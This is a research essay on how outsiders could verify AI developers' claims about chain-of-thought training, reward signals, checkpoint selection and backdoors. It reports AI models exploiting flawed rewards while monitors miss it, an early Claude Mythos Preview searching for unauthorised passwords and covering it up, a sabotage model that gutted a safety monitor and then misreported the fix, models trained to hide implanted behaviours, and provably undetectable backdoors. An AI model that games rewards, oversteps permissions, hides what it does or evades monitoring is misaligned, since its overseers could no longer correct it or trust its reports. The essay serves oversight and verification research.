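OpenAI made a less exact version of this comparison. Graders with access to the reasoning agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. OpenAI's monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning, changed little over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

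Redwood Research, which saw the post in draft, mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage was unlikely. Its reviewer estimated that the tests removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused him. The tests made it unlikely that the error had a large, easily measured effect, but they could have missed a small one. For example, if two blind graders with different instructions disagree in 3% of cases, comparing them cannot rule out that access to the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

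Whether 1% matters depends on the size of the run. Redwood guessed that the training might have involved ten trillion tokens. The affected part would then come to

$$10^{13} \times 0.015 \times 0.01 = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

or 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood considered it plausible that this was more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how fast such training makes reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI had not given the true scale, which is commercially sensitive.

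Redwood also described a kind of damage that would not change the monitorability score. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, or 1.5 in every 100,000 episodes of the whole run (the review gives a figure ten times too high), and the grader marked it down each time. The model might learn to leave out such remarks and otherwise reason as before. A monitor might still notice if the model tried to do something harmful, but researchers would have lost early evidence that something was wrong with its aims. Redwood estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the error had suppressed such evidence. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reason.

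OpenAI partly answered the question of scale with several experiments in which it had deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning. All but one affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. Various properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, did not change. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI had studied, but pointed out that rare remarks about bad intentions might disappear at a different rate.

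According to the review, how convincing the post is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. A reader who assumes that the missing details would support the company will find the post very reasonable. A reader who counts only the evidence presented will find it somewhat weaker, because OpenAI several times states that something is fine without showing why. A reader who suspects OpenAI of choosing its evidence to reassure people should find the post "absolutely not convincing", in Redwood's words. A verifier who doesn't trust the developer has to read it in this last way. OpenAI did add answers to the reviewer's most important questions after seeing the first version of his review, so outside review improved the evidence even though the reviewer had no formal powers.

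Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from limits on access and money. A verifier with the saved episodes could measure exactly how much each score changed when the grader saw the reasoning. She could then train GPT-5.4 Thinking again without the fault, more than once if necessary, and search both versions for rare remarks.

### Three claims in one sentence

People who say that they did not train on the chain of thought may mean any of these:

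1. No grader received the text.
2. No score depended on it.
3. No training pressure reached it by any route.

The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the claim that no grader received the reasoning. They did not necessarily refute the claim that scores did not depend on the reasoning, since a grader can receive it and ignore it. A score can also depend on reasoning that no grader read, for example if training software subtracts points for long answers and includes the reasoning tokens in the count. As long as the transcript covers every stage of training, a verifier can in principle check the first claim by inspecting the graders' inputs and the second by recomputing the scores.

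The claim about pressure goes much further, and in its literal form it is false for ordinary reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and a common method compares each attempt's reward R with the average for the group of G attempts. In the version that Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use, the update follows

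$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(z_{i,t} \mid z_{i,<t}, q)\Big], \qquad A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_j R_j$$

where π is the probability that the model assigns to each token, and z stands for all the tokens of an attempt, reasoning included. Suppose two of eight attempts earn 1 and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so A is 0.75 for the successful attempts, and the update makes every token in them more likely. The grader may have seen only the answers, but the update also changes how the model reasons.

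A developer could reasonably reply that it meant only pressure on the reasoning to look good. Such pressure can arise in several ways even if no grader reads the reasoning.

A model can learn by imitation to keep harmful content out of its reasoning. Early in training, Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones in the same way. The first models in this chain did have some incentive to keep such content out. Filters with access to the reasoning also helped select some of the transcripts. Such a filter gives no score, but if it discards examples with alarming reasoning, the next model will have fewer of them to imitate. Redwood has the same concern about OpenAI, which also trains some models on the outputs of their predecessors.

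Another is spillover, in which a model applies what it learned about its answers to its reasoning. If graders penalise suspicious remarks in the answer, the model may stop making them in the reasoning too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He attributes this largely to Anthropic's training, but not mainly to the accidents. He thinks Anthropic's models don't separate reasoning from answer very sharply, and sometimes think in the answer.

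Yan and Hewitt found that a badly chosen reward can be enough, even if the grader sees only the output. They trained three open models with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In the first task, the prompt set a word limit, and the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In the second, the model compared two responses that people had liked equally, and got the highest reward for preferring Google's Gemini's response to Anthropic's Claude's. In the third, it got a point for code that passed some but not all of the tests. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards that matched the instructions.

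The models with the flawed rewards learned to exploit them in 87% of cases on average, against 5% for the comparison models. A monitor that read the instructions and the chain of thought flagged only 18% of these exploits. In the word-limit task, a model might reason about how to stay within the limit and then write three times as much as the prompt allowed. These results come from small fine-tuning runs with LoRA, using rewards much more perverse than a typical mistake. Writing too much requires no planning, so the model had little need to reason about it. A harmful project with many steps might leave more traces in the model's reasoning. But for models like these, the invented developer's reward claim could be true in both its narrower senses, and monitoring their reasoning would still miss most of the exploits.

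*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes, including training that compresses the reasoning and the after-effects of training on synthetic documents. A verifier with unlimited money could test each known cause by training the model with and without it. She could not test "any route", because nobody has a complete list. The claim about pressure is therefore unverifiable in principle unless the developer names the routes it means. For imitation, she would also have to examine the training of every ancestor model.

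Redwood's reviewer therefore warns companies and activists against concentrating too much on accidental grading. The hypothetical developer wants to rely on monitoring after release, so its safety case needs evidence that the finished model's reasoning reveals what the model does. The developer could try to make the reasoning more revealing. Anwar and colleagues propose an extra training stage that strengthens the link between the reasoning and the output, and report that it recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in three models with deliberately degraded reasoning. A verifier could test the result without knowing the model's training history. But, as Redwood pointed out about OpenAI's score, a good average is compatible with the loss of a few rare but important remarks.

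### What a score measures

Developers also make claims about what a reward was for, such as that they rewarded honesty. The verifier can confirm that a committed reward model gave one answer 7.3 and another 5.1, and that training used these scores, but she cannot tell from the code, weights and scores alone whether the higher-scoring answer was more honest.

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) shows how far a reward signal can unintentionally depart from the objective it was meant to serve. It traces how a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors spread through several OpenAI models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later noticed that its optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Researchers then compared answers to the same tasks with and without these words. The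 reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style had favoured the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

A verifier who checked that reward during training would have found nothing wrong, because the committed grader gave the recorded scores and the training software used them. The developer's description was still inaccurate. The effect also spread beyond the setting the developer had designed the reward for. Mentions of goblins became more common even without the Nerdy instructions, and they ended up in the fine-tuning data of GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause.

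To test a claim that a grader rewards honesty, a verifier can write pairs of answers that differ only in whether they are true and see which the grader prefers. If it often prefers the false one, that is evidence against the claim. Anthropic found a related weakness when it tested whether its training monitors could detect known ways of gaming a reward. The monitors caught about 90% of the examples, but they did not reliably catch a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

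Such tests need somebody who knows the right answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatic checkers are exact in mathematics and code, but that elsewhere developers use rubrics, learned judges or hand-written rules without measuring how far these depart from the real objective. A rising reward may then mean that the model is improving or exploiting the checker. The researchers built tasks in which they could calculate the true reward exactly. In these tasks, an audit of the checker alone, together with a short trial of how often its scores hit their ceiling, predicted what kind of failure a training run would produce. A verifier could use the same approach wherever she can work out the true reward. For honesty, she can do this when the model reports a known fact, but not when it reports its own intentions, because nobody has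 an independent record of those.

Claims about human ratings can also be verified only in part. Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, among other tasks. A developer can prove which instructions it committed to and, if the raters sign their choices, which rater made each choice. But it cannot prove that a rater read both answers or chose the one she believed was better. She may have clicked at random, guessed what the company wanted, or asked a chatbot.

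Hidden test questions can catch some careless rating. If a developer mixes in 20 pairs with an obvious right choice and requires 15 correct answers, a rater who clicks at random has about a 2% chance of passing. But a rater who recognises the test pairs can answer those carefully and rush through the rest. The developer could also have several people judge each pair independently and publish how often they disagreed. High agreement would make random clicking unlikely, but the raters might agree only because they all assumed the longer answer was more careful.

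## Claims about selection among runs and checkpoints

The checks described so far start from the run that produced the released model. A verifier could confirm that run's compute, data and rewards exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the developer may have trained many models and shown her only the one that passed the safety test. The invented developer's selection claim tries to rule this out by stating that it trained no other candidate for release.

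### How extra candidates weaken a pass

Suppose an unsafe model passes a safety test by luck with probability α. If the developer tests n unsafe candidates and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

With α at 5%, the chance that at least one candidate passes by luck is 23% for five candidates, 40% for ten and, as in the earlier example, 64% for twenty. A developer that releases a candidate that passed by luck can truthfully report its score and everything else about how it trained that model.

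But the verifier should draw a much weaker conclusion from the pass. Suppose she thinks the developer's methods are equally likely to produce only safe models or only unsafe ones, and that safe models always pass. If the developer tested a single model and it passed, the probability that it is unsafe is 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 5%. If the developer tested twenty and kept one that passed, the probability is 0.64 ÷ 1.64, or about 39%. As the number of candidates grows, the probability approaches 50%, her estimate before the test.

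Real candidates are not independent, because neighbouring checkpoints share almost all of their training and even separate runs often use the same data. If twenty checkpoints fall into four independent groups whose members always pass or fail together, the chance of a lucky pass is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If all twenty pass or fail together, it is 5%. A developer that chooses among the last few checkpoints of one run therefore probably has a much lower chance of a lucky pass than 64%.

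Correlation also makes agreement among candidates less reassuring. Twenty unsafe models with independent errors would almost never all pass, but if their errors are perfectly correlated, they all pass 5% of the time, so twenty passes are no better evidence than one.

If the verifier knows how many candidates the developer tested, she doesn't need to know the correlation between their results. When each of n unsafe candidates has a chance α of passing, the chance that at least one passes is at most n × α. For twenty candidates, she could make the test strict enough that an unsafe model passes only 0.25% of the time, which keeps that chance at or below 5%. This is the Bonferroni correction. But she has to get n from the developer.

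### Where the choosing happens

A model can pass a safety test by luck only if someone runs the test on it, so if the developer trains twenty models, picks the best at coding, and tests only that one for safety, the chance of a lucky pass is still 5%, unless skill at coding also helps an unsafe model pass. The hypothetical developer could therefore replace its selection claim with a more useful one: "We ran this safety test on n sets of weights, and these are all the results." This would also avoid the argument over what counts as a candidate.

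Developers choose at several levels, and each leaves different records.

| What the developer chooses among | How the options differ | What would show the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | Length of training | The saved checkpoints, and a log of test results with a fingerprint of the weights behind each |
| Random seeds | Starting weights and order of the data | A list of every seed tried, and scheduler entries for runs with otherwise identical settings |
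| Settings | Learning rate, mix of data and similar choices | Configuration files and results of trial runs |
| Whole runs | Any part of the data, code or method | Scheduler logs, electricity and cloud bills, and stored weights |
| Ideas from earlier projects | What the researchers already expect to work | Old test results, internal reports, messages and interviews |

Selection among the checkpoints of one run is the easiest to examine. A verifier with the full transcript can run the test on every checkpoint and see whether the released one did unusually well. Merging makes this harder, because a developer can average the weights of any group of checkpoints, as Ettinger and colleagues did with two runs when they made Olmo 3. Twenty saved checkpoints give more than a million possible equal-weight averages (2²⁰ − 1), none of which requires further training.

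Testing a candidate also takes very little compute. Twenty models of 405 billion parameters would need about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process 1,000 questions of 512 tokens each. The hypothetical developer's cluster could do this in just over a second at its training speed. Even if testing were a hundred times less efficient, a verifier who looked only for large training jobs would not notice it.

Ideas are the hardest to trace because the relevant tests may have been run years earlier, on another model. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) states that Claude Mythos Preview cooperated with misuse less than half as often as its predecessor in adversarial tests. It presents this as a good sign for the training methods, which Anthropic will also use for future models. Reusing methods this way is sensible, but a later team that adopts them and trains only one model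 can truthfully report one candidate, even though earlier test results influenced how it trained that model.

### Why an authentic transcript does not show the number of attempts

The random seed in the protocol of Choi and colleagues depends partly on a 32-bit number, which the developer chooses from about 4.3 billion possible values.

If the hypothetical developer trains with twenty different numbers and reports only the best run, the verifier will recompute the seed, find that it matches the starting weights and the order of the data, and accept the transcript. The transcript is genuine, but the protocol doesn't let her determine how many other runs the developer tried.

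Removing the developer's number would not solve this, because the seed also depends on every document. The developer could get a different seed by adding a space to the end of a single document. A zero-knowledge proof of the run would leave the same gap, because the developer could produce one for any of its twenty runs.

### Evidence from a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of choosing among variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to score each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several unreleased variants in private and publish only the score they liked best. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard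 for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories in those months.

They also tried the practice themselves. Many of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site, and they secretly submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The 17-point difference is within the margin of error of about 20 points on each score, so it came from chance, but a company allowed to withdraw the lower score would have moved up the ranking without improving its model. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

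How much a company gains from many variants is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but they report about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. They also didn't know the scores of Meta's private variants. Their evidence therefore shows that Meta could choose among variants, but not how much the choice raised its published score.

Repeated attempts can also teach a developer what the test is like. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the questions that visitors asked on the site rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, raising the share of the site's data in fine-tuning from none to 70% raised models' win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A developer that makes many attempts at a safety test could similarly train on the test's questions, unless the examiner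 changes them each time.

Outsiders could count Meta's variants because the votes took place on a website Meta didn't run. Singh and colleagues could not have counted them if Meta had tested the variants on its own computers, with its own staff as judges. Developers do most pre-release safety testing internally, where outsiders cannot make this kind of count.

### When safety tests guide the training

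The system cards of 2026 describe testing many versions of a model as normal practice. Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5 says that the company usually evaluates several snapshots for dangerous capabilities during training, then bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The trend gives some protection against luck. If a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge rose steadily through eight snapshots and then dropped just below the danger threshold in the ninth, a reader who saw all nine scores would be suspicious of the last.

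The company also ran its tests for harmful or deceptive tendencies throughout the later stages of training. A developer that sees a bad result will usually try to fix it, which is better for users. But the test then becomes part of how the developer makes the model. If the developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes, the model will eventually pass whether or not the underlying problem is gone. A pass that was bound to happen is very weak evidence, so the verifier is in almost the same position as with an unlimited number of candidates.

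Claude Mythos Preview shows both the benefit and the difficulty. During internal use, early versions sometimes took reckless actions, such as searching for passwords they had no permission to use, and in rare cases tried to cover them up. Anthropic changed the training at several points to address these behaviours, and the most severe incidents all involved versions that predated some of the most effective changes. The company found no clear case of a cover-up in the final version.

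This is better evidence than a pass on a test that the developer had trained towards, because much of it comes from monitoring the model in real work. But cover-ups occurred in less than one in a million transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool to begin with. If an unchanged model had a rate of exactly one in a million, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no cases in 3 million transcripts. To tell an improvement from luck, the verifier would therefore need to know how many transcripts came from the final version.

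The Opus 5 card states that, with marked exceptions, none of Anthropic's tests for these tendencies use the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as training. This separation prevents the model from simply learning the answers, but researchers can still learn which training methods lead to good results on those tests and reuse those methods.

A developer can also search each snapshot for new faults instead of repeating a fixed list of questions. A model is less likely to pass such a search by accident. But if the developer trains until the search finds nothing, it has chosen a model whose remaining faults, if any, are ones the search cannot find. One such fault could be recognising the test. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural test. If some versions behave well only when they suspect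 a test, selecting for good behaviour in tests may favour them.

The number of candidates hardly matters when a test usually misses the fault. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic held a 24-hour review with about a dozen kinds of checks. The review found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead, but it missed the most worrying behaviours, which appeared only in later use. If an unsafe model passes a test 95% of the time because the fault shows up only in long sessions, a developer doesn't need to try twenty candidates to get one that passes. Such a test has to be improved before selection among candidates is worth worrying about.

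### Five remedies and how a dishonest developer would respond

A public source of random numbers would stop the developer from picking its own seed. The developer would first commit to its data, code and settings, and then use the next number the source published as its seed. But it could still choose among seeds by making twenty commitments to datasets that differ by a single space, and later revealing only one. The remedy therefore works only if all commitments are public and somebody counts them.

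A register of runs would provide that count. Medical journals similarly ask researchers to register clinical trials in advance, so that a company can't run ten trials and publish only the one that favours its drug. An AI developer would enter each run before it started, with fingerprints of the data, code and settings, and later add whether it had finished, abandoned or released the model. Leaving a run off the register would itself break the rule, so a verifier who found an unregistered run would not have to prove that the resulting model was a candidate.

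The register needs a minimum compute limit, or it would fill up with thousands of minor experiments. But fine-tuning the invented developer's model on 305 million tokens takes only about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so with a limit of 10²³ FLOP the developer could make more than a hundred such variants without registering any, even if the limit applied to their combined compute. The verifier would also have to find any large runs that the developer left out of the register.

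Complete compute accounting, which aims to find such runs, would work well against repeated pre-training, because twenty runs like the declared one would occupy the developer's 16,384 chips for 3.7 years. Repeated fine-tuning is much easier to hide. At 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP each, Erben and colleagues' guess for Meta's largest model, twenty attempts would take about 12 days on the same cluster. A company with 100,000 such chips would use about 0.6% of its compute for the year on them, far less than the 5% that might remain unexplained even after a careful count. Compute accounting would be practically useless against a developer that merges saved checkpoints.

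The developer could instead commit to a selection rule before training, such as saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, releasing the one with the highest coding score, and running the safety test on that one only. A verifier with the checkpoints can recompute the coding scores and confirm that the developer followed the rule. This is the best remedy for selection within a single run, because the verifier has a definite list to check.

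A good rule must use separate tests to select the model and to provide evidence of its safety. If the rule is to release the checkpoint with the best safety score, the developer can follow it and still benefit from a score that was high partly by luck. Rules are also hard to write in advance, because runs crash and researchers find bugs. A strict rule would then force the developer to release a model it knew to be faulty or to break its commitment. A looser rule could allow exceptions if the developer recorded its reasons at the time, but the verifier would have to judge whether those reasons were genuine. The register would still be necessary, because a developer that disliked the outcome could abandon the run and commit to a new one.

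The remaining remedy is to choose the test only after the developer has committed to the weights, as in the design of Liang and colleagues. The examiner can then count the attempts and make the test stricter each time. If an unsafe model has a 2.5% chance of passing on the first attempt, and that chance halves with each further attempt, the total chance of an unsafe model passing stays below 5% however many attempts the developer makes. The stricter tests must also be longer, or safe models will fail more often.

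She would also have to keep every result. Singh and colleagues likewise recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish all scores, including those of private variants, and limit each company to a fixed number of variants at a time, for example three. They still see good reasons for private testing, which lets visitors try models in development.

Developers could still practise on similar tests beforehand. The Opus 5 card reports a test of coding tasks in which an automated attacker tried to trick the model with hidden instructions, using methods it had learned on earlier models. It succeeded in 0.56% of its attempts. An attacker that could practise on the finished Opus 5 might do better, and the card warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. An examiner who waits for the final weights should therefore also look for new weaknesses in them, which takes more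 skill than writing new questions of a familiar kind.

### Whether a complete register is possible

Proposals for compute accounting differ in how complete a register of runs they could provide. If Cankaya's system could identify every input that a model processes, its records would show tests as well as training, and a verifier could in principle count how many sets of weights the developer had tried. Baker and colleagues want to catch large jobs, which would include extra pre-training runs but few of the variants that need less compute. Erben and colleagues propose totals that leave out failed runs, so a regulator that collected only those totals could not see how many attempts came before the successful one.

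A complete register of large runs seems attainable in principle, to the extent that someone can account for all the chips. A register of every choice doesn't seem attainable, because a researcher who remembers that a data mixture did well in last year's safety test can use that knowledge without running anything. The literal selection claim is therefore one of the hardest of the invented developer's four claims to confirm. The narrower claim about how often the developer took a particular test is much easier to confirm, provided an outside examiner holds the test.

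How much effort to put into a register depends on how much developers gain from choosing among versions of a model. An open developer could measure this by training twenty versions with different seeds and settings, giving them all the same safety test, and having outsiders test the best one with new questions. If its score dropped sharply, luck had played a large part in the choice. The pattern of passes and failures would also show whether the twenty versions behave more like twenty independent candidates or two. If the drop was small for several kinds of safety test, verifiers could accept an incomplete register.

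The register itself would need a separate trial. One team inside a company would secretly train and test extra variants of different sizes, and a second team would try to find them using the register, the scheduler logs and the power records. If the second team found the extra pre-training runs but missed most of the small fine-tuning runs and merged models, regulators would do better to spend their money on examiners with fresh tests than on a longer list of runs.

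## Claims that no record, audit or proof could confirm

Suppose every method described so far worked perfectly. The verifier would have an exact record of every computation in the hypothetical developer's data centres, including failed runs, small fine-tuning jobs and merged checkpoints. She would also have every internal message and a recording of every meeting, and she would know that all these records were genuine. She could then check nearly every claim the developer made about compute, data, rewards and selection, as long as the claim was worded precisely enough.

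The developer's safety case may also need the statements below. Evidence in the record could disprove any of them, but finding no such evidence would not prove them true.

| Statement | What a perfect record could contain that would refute it |
|---|---|
| "We did not choose this run because it looked safe." | A message from the person who chose it, giving the safety score as the reason |
| "Nobody here knew of the flaw." | One e-mail that describes it |
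| "Safety training removed the harmful tendency and did not just hide it." | A later test in which the released model shows the tendency |
| "The model lacks the skill because we filtered the data." | Many unfiltered runs that lack the skill as well |
| "Nobody has altered the model since the safety test." | A job that starts from the tested weights and saves different ones |
| "The model has no hidden goal." | A conversation in which the model pursues one |
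| "The model has no backdoor." | Code that plants one |

### Intentions and knowledge

A developer might want to show that a run's safety score owes little to lucky selection, and so claim that it did not choose the run for that score. But if the run came first on both safety and coding, as in the earlier example, the scores are consistent with either motive. Even a recording of the selection meeting may contain only the reason the manager chose to give. The claim also depends on what she would have done if the safety score had been poor, which it was not.

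The developer could withhold the safety results from the manager until she had chosen. The verifier could then check the access logs instead of having to determine the manager's motive, but still could not rule out that a colleague had told the manager the results in conversation.

"Nobody knew of the flaw" is a claim about what was absent from people's minds. A researcher may notice a strange answer, suspect a serious fault and tell no one. A record can also contain a flaw that nobody has noticed, as happened with the graders that received the chain of thought at Anthropic and OpenAI.

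This could become more common as AI systems do more of the work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which three models were trained to sabotage the company. One was given the job of repairing a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model deleted the patterns the monitor used to recognise deception, then reported that it had simplified the program and fixed the service. A complete log would contain the deletions, but an engineer who read only the report would not know about them. The verifier could confirm that the developer carried out a stated list of checks before release, which is a more useful claim than one about what everybody knew.

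### What caused the result

To test a claim about causes, the verifier can train the model again with one change. For the claim about filtering, she would train many models with the filter and many without it, using different random seeds. If 60% of the unfiltered models have the dangerous skill and only 20% of the filtered ones do, the filter works. With enough runs, she can measure its average effect as precisely as she likes.

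She still does not know whether the filter is the reason that the released model lacks the skill. Imagine that every filtered run has an unfiltered counterpart, and let a be the share of pairs in which only the unfiltered model has the skill. Since 60% of unfiltered models have it, and at most 20% of pairs can have it both with and without the filter,

$$0.6-0.2 \le a \le 0.6$$

The released model is one of the 80% of filtered models that lack the skill, so the chance that the filter made the difference for this model is between 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 50% and 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 75%. More runs of the same kind would not narrow this range, because they measure how often models in each group have the skill, not whether a particular filtered model would have had it without the filter.

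If the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, she could try to repeat the released model's run without the filter. But she would have to decide where in the data to put the missing documents, and her choice could change every later batch. Under the protocol of Choi and colleagues, changing the dataset would also change the seed, and therefore the starting weights. The released run therefore has many possible unfiltered counterparts, and some may produce a model with the skill while others do not. If the developer specifies one counterpart exactly, she can run it, but the result confirms only a claim about that run and the released one.

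When repeating a training run is too expensive, an investigator has to extrapolate from smaller experiments. In its review of OpenAI's accidental grading, Redwood Research assumed that training pressure at one ten-thousandth of full strength has about the same effect as full-strength pressure on one ten-thousandth as many examples. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against this assumption, but thought that the AI companies' reinforcement learning teams probably knew much more about it.

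It is even harder to show that safety training removed a tendency rather than hid it, because the model would do well on the developer's tests either way. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The models confessed much less often, but all of them still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did. An auditor who only asked the models about themselves might have concluded that the training had removed the behaviours.

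Sheshadri and colleagues could tell the difference because they knew which behaviour to test for. A verifier who doesn't know this could fine-tune the model further to see whether the tendency comes back. If it returns after a few examples, safety training probably only suppressed it. If it doesn't, she can be more confident that it is gone, but other examples might still bring it back.

### Changes outside the record

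No entry in a record can show that nothing happened outside it. For a large training run, the verifier can try to count the chips that could have done the work, but a small adjustment takes too few chips for this to be a useful check. In the earlier example, training on 305 million tokens undid the filtering. With LoRA, which needs relatively little memory, 16 H100s at 40% utilization could train the invented developer's model on that many tokens in less than a day and a half. These chips would fit in two servers, which somebody could rent under another name.

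An insider could also change the weights without any training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites work by Draguns and colleagues that builds a hidden mechanism directly into a language model's weights. Accounting for training compute would not reveal such a change.

A verifier can use a fingerprint or a proof like FlashProve to confirm that the model copy she is examining is the one that was tested, but not to rule out an altered copy running somewhere else.

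### From a verified process to the model's goals

Suppose no altered copy exists. With exact arithmetic, the training record fully determines the weights. But nobody can yet reliably tell from the weights what a large model will try to do in situations unlike its training.

The rewards do not settle this, because they depend only on how the model behaves during training. Suppose two goals, G and G′, lead to the same behaviour on every training example x:

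$$G(x)=G'(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the training data}$$

A model that pursues G then receives the same rewards as one that pursues G′. For instance, the invented developer might reward code that passes a set of tests. One model's goal might be to write working code, and another's to make the tests pass. They write the same code as long as the tests are sound, but the second would exploit a faulty test. A third model might write good code only while it believes that someone is checking, and it would receive the same rewards as the other two.

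The number of answer patterns consistent with the same training results doubles with each yes-or-no decision that never came up in training, so 20 such decisions allow about a million patterns (2²⁰). Training probably favours some of these patterns strongly, and most of them would be bizarre. That is a good reason to consider some goals more likely than others, but nobody has a theory precise enough to calculate the probabilities for a large model.

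Reading the training data may not reveal what the model learned either. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained new models on answers that *AuditBench* models had given to ordinary questions. One *AuditBench* model becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The training data contained only single answers, which could not show this pattern, yet the model trained on them could describe it in detail. This is a more complex case of the subliminal learning described earlier.

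### A theorem about backdoors that no efficient test can find

A developer might also plant a dangerous behaviour deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any rejected application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

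The researchers first consider a bank that can query the model but cannot examine its weights. They assume only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. From this they prove that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Without the backdoor's key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ.

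Their stronger theorem applies even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. For every efficient test T, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the model,

$$\big|\Pr[T(h)=1]-\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here n measures the size of the problem, and negl(n) shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n. So an efficient test flags the backdoored model almost exactly as often as the honest one.

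Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. The weights leading into that layer are random and stay fixed, so training sets only the output weights. For one kind, the theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. For the other kind, the theorem assumes that a faint pattern planted in random data is hard to find.

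Pre-training changes all of a large language model's many layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the random starting weights could survive such training. The theorem therefore does not show that the invented developer could hide a backdoor this way. But it does show that, for some models, passing every efficient test would be no evidence that the model has no backdoor.

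Even a proof that every training step was correct would not expose the backdoor, because the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers, require a proof that the trainer sampled them correctly, or have several parties generate them together.

Choi and colleagues' seed rule should also help, because it stops the developer from freely choosing the starting weights. A strict enough record could therefore rule out this kind of tampering, even though no efficient test of the finished model could detect it. But the hypothetical developer also chooses the data, the code and the model's design. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it much harder to verify a company that contributes expertise as well as computing power. Choi and colleagues acknowledge their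 protocol would miss backdoors planted through small direct changes to the weights.

### Later work on planting and removing backdoors

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the stronger result to larger networks, including language models. It relies on obfuscation that makes a program unreadable without changing what it does. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that such obfuscation is still impractical. The honest models in the comparison must also contain obfuscated programs, which ordinary models don't contain.

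*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that needs no obfuscation and works in networks with many layers. The first layer must be random and fixed, and must compress the input. The remaining layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The key holder can then turn any input into a very different one that receives almost the same output. If the first layer compresses the input strongly, even a verifier with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the backdoored model from the honest one.

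An honest model of this kind also contains such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently without the key. An honest and a dishonest developer could therefore release the same weights and differ only in what they know. Revealing a pair would show that a developer knows one, but an honest developer has no way to show that it knows none.

Kaneko's own, more encouraging result concerns backdoors planted only through the labels of training examples, such as examples that pair a secret trigger with a harmful reply. Kaneko proves that a trainer cannot hide the trigger's rule the way one hides a cryptographic key. If ordinary training can teach the model the rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with as many similar examples can learn it by the same training.

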